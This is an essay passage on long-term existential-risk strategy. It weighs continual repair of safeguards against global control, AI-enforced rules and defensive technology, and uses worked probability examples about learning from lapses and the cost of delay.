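Reaching existential security is the first of three stages in Ord's strategy for humanity. The EA Forum divides this stage into avoiding immediate failure and then "making eventual failure impossible". An alternative is to keep repairing safeguards, as in the earlier lapse-and-repair model, without trying to make failure impossible.

The approach works well for harms that build up slowly. Illegal CFC-11 emissions from China, for example, went on for years but only delayed the ozone layer's recovery. Bostrom similarly argues that because the emissions that cause global warming take a long time to reach dangerous levels, governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. But an engineered pandemic could spread around the world before anyone restored the rule that should have prevented it.

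Continual repair can work indefinitely only if lapses become less dangerous. Suppose the next serious lapse has a 0.1% chance of causing irreversible harm. If every later lapse is just as dangerous, such harm is eventually certain. If people learn from every lapse, so that each is 1% less likely to cause irreversible harm than the one before, their chance of avoiding it forever is about 90%.

So people need to keep their ability to learn, which can also decline, even if no particular treaty or safeguard has to last. After the floods on the Vltava, people in the Czech lands seem to have stayed cautious for only about 25 years. If lapses came more than 25 years apart, each generation might have to learn the same lesson again. People can also make repair easier by slowing the harm. Food reserves, protected shelters and stockpiles of medical equipment would give survivors more time to recover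 from a disaster that a safeguard had failed to prevent.

### Which failures people could undo

| Approach | What it assumes | How it could fail | Can people undo the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global control | A world authority can form peacefully and stay competent and accountable | Tyranny, decay or a war over who controls it | Probably not, if it has strong surveillance and no rivals |
| AI-enforced rules | Developers can give AI exactly the goals they intend, and those goals are right | AI enforces a mistake | Only if the rules can expire or change |
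| Defensive technology | Protection can keep up with attack | Attackers get round it, or people neglect it | Usually, unless the first attack is catastrophic |
| Continual repair | People notice lapses quickly and keep learning from them | A lapse causes irreversible harm first | Yes, until that happens |

This is a good reason to try defensive technology and faster repair first, but waiting to try the others adds risk. Suppose a technology carries a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and global control would remove that risk but has a 5% chance of turning into permanent tyranny. Suppose also that the two outcomes are equally bad. Waiting 20 years adds about two percentage points of extinction risk, so it is worthwhile if people can use that time to design a system with less than a 3% chance of becoming a tyranny. If the technology instead carries a 1% risk each year, waiting adds about 18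 points, and no improvement in the design could make up for that because it could remove at most five.

Defensive technology can lower the yearly risk, giving people more time to find safer forms of control or to discover that they don't need any. Waiting might still make control harder if states come to depend on a dangerous technology, as they did on nuclear weapons. But if the danger will soon pass anyway, as the time-of-perils hypothesis holds, a permanent world authority would outlast its purpose, and people might have no way to get rid of it.
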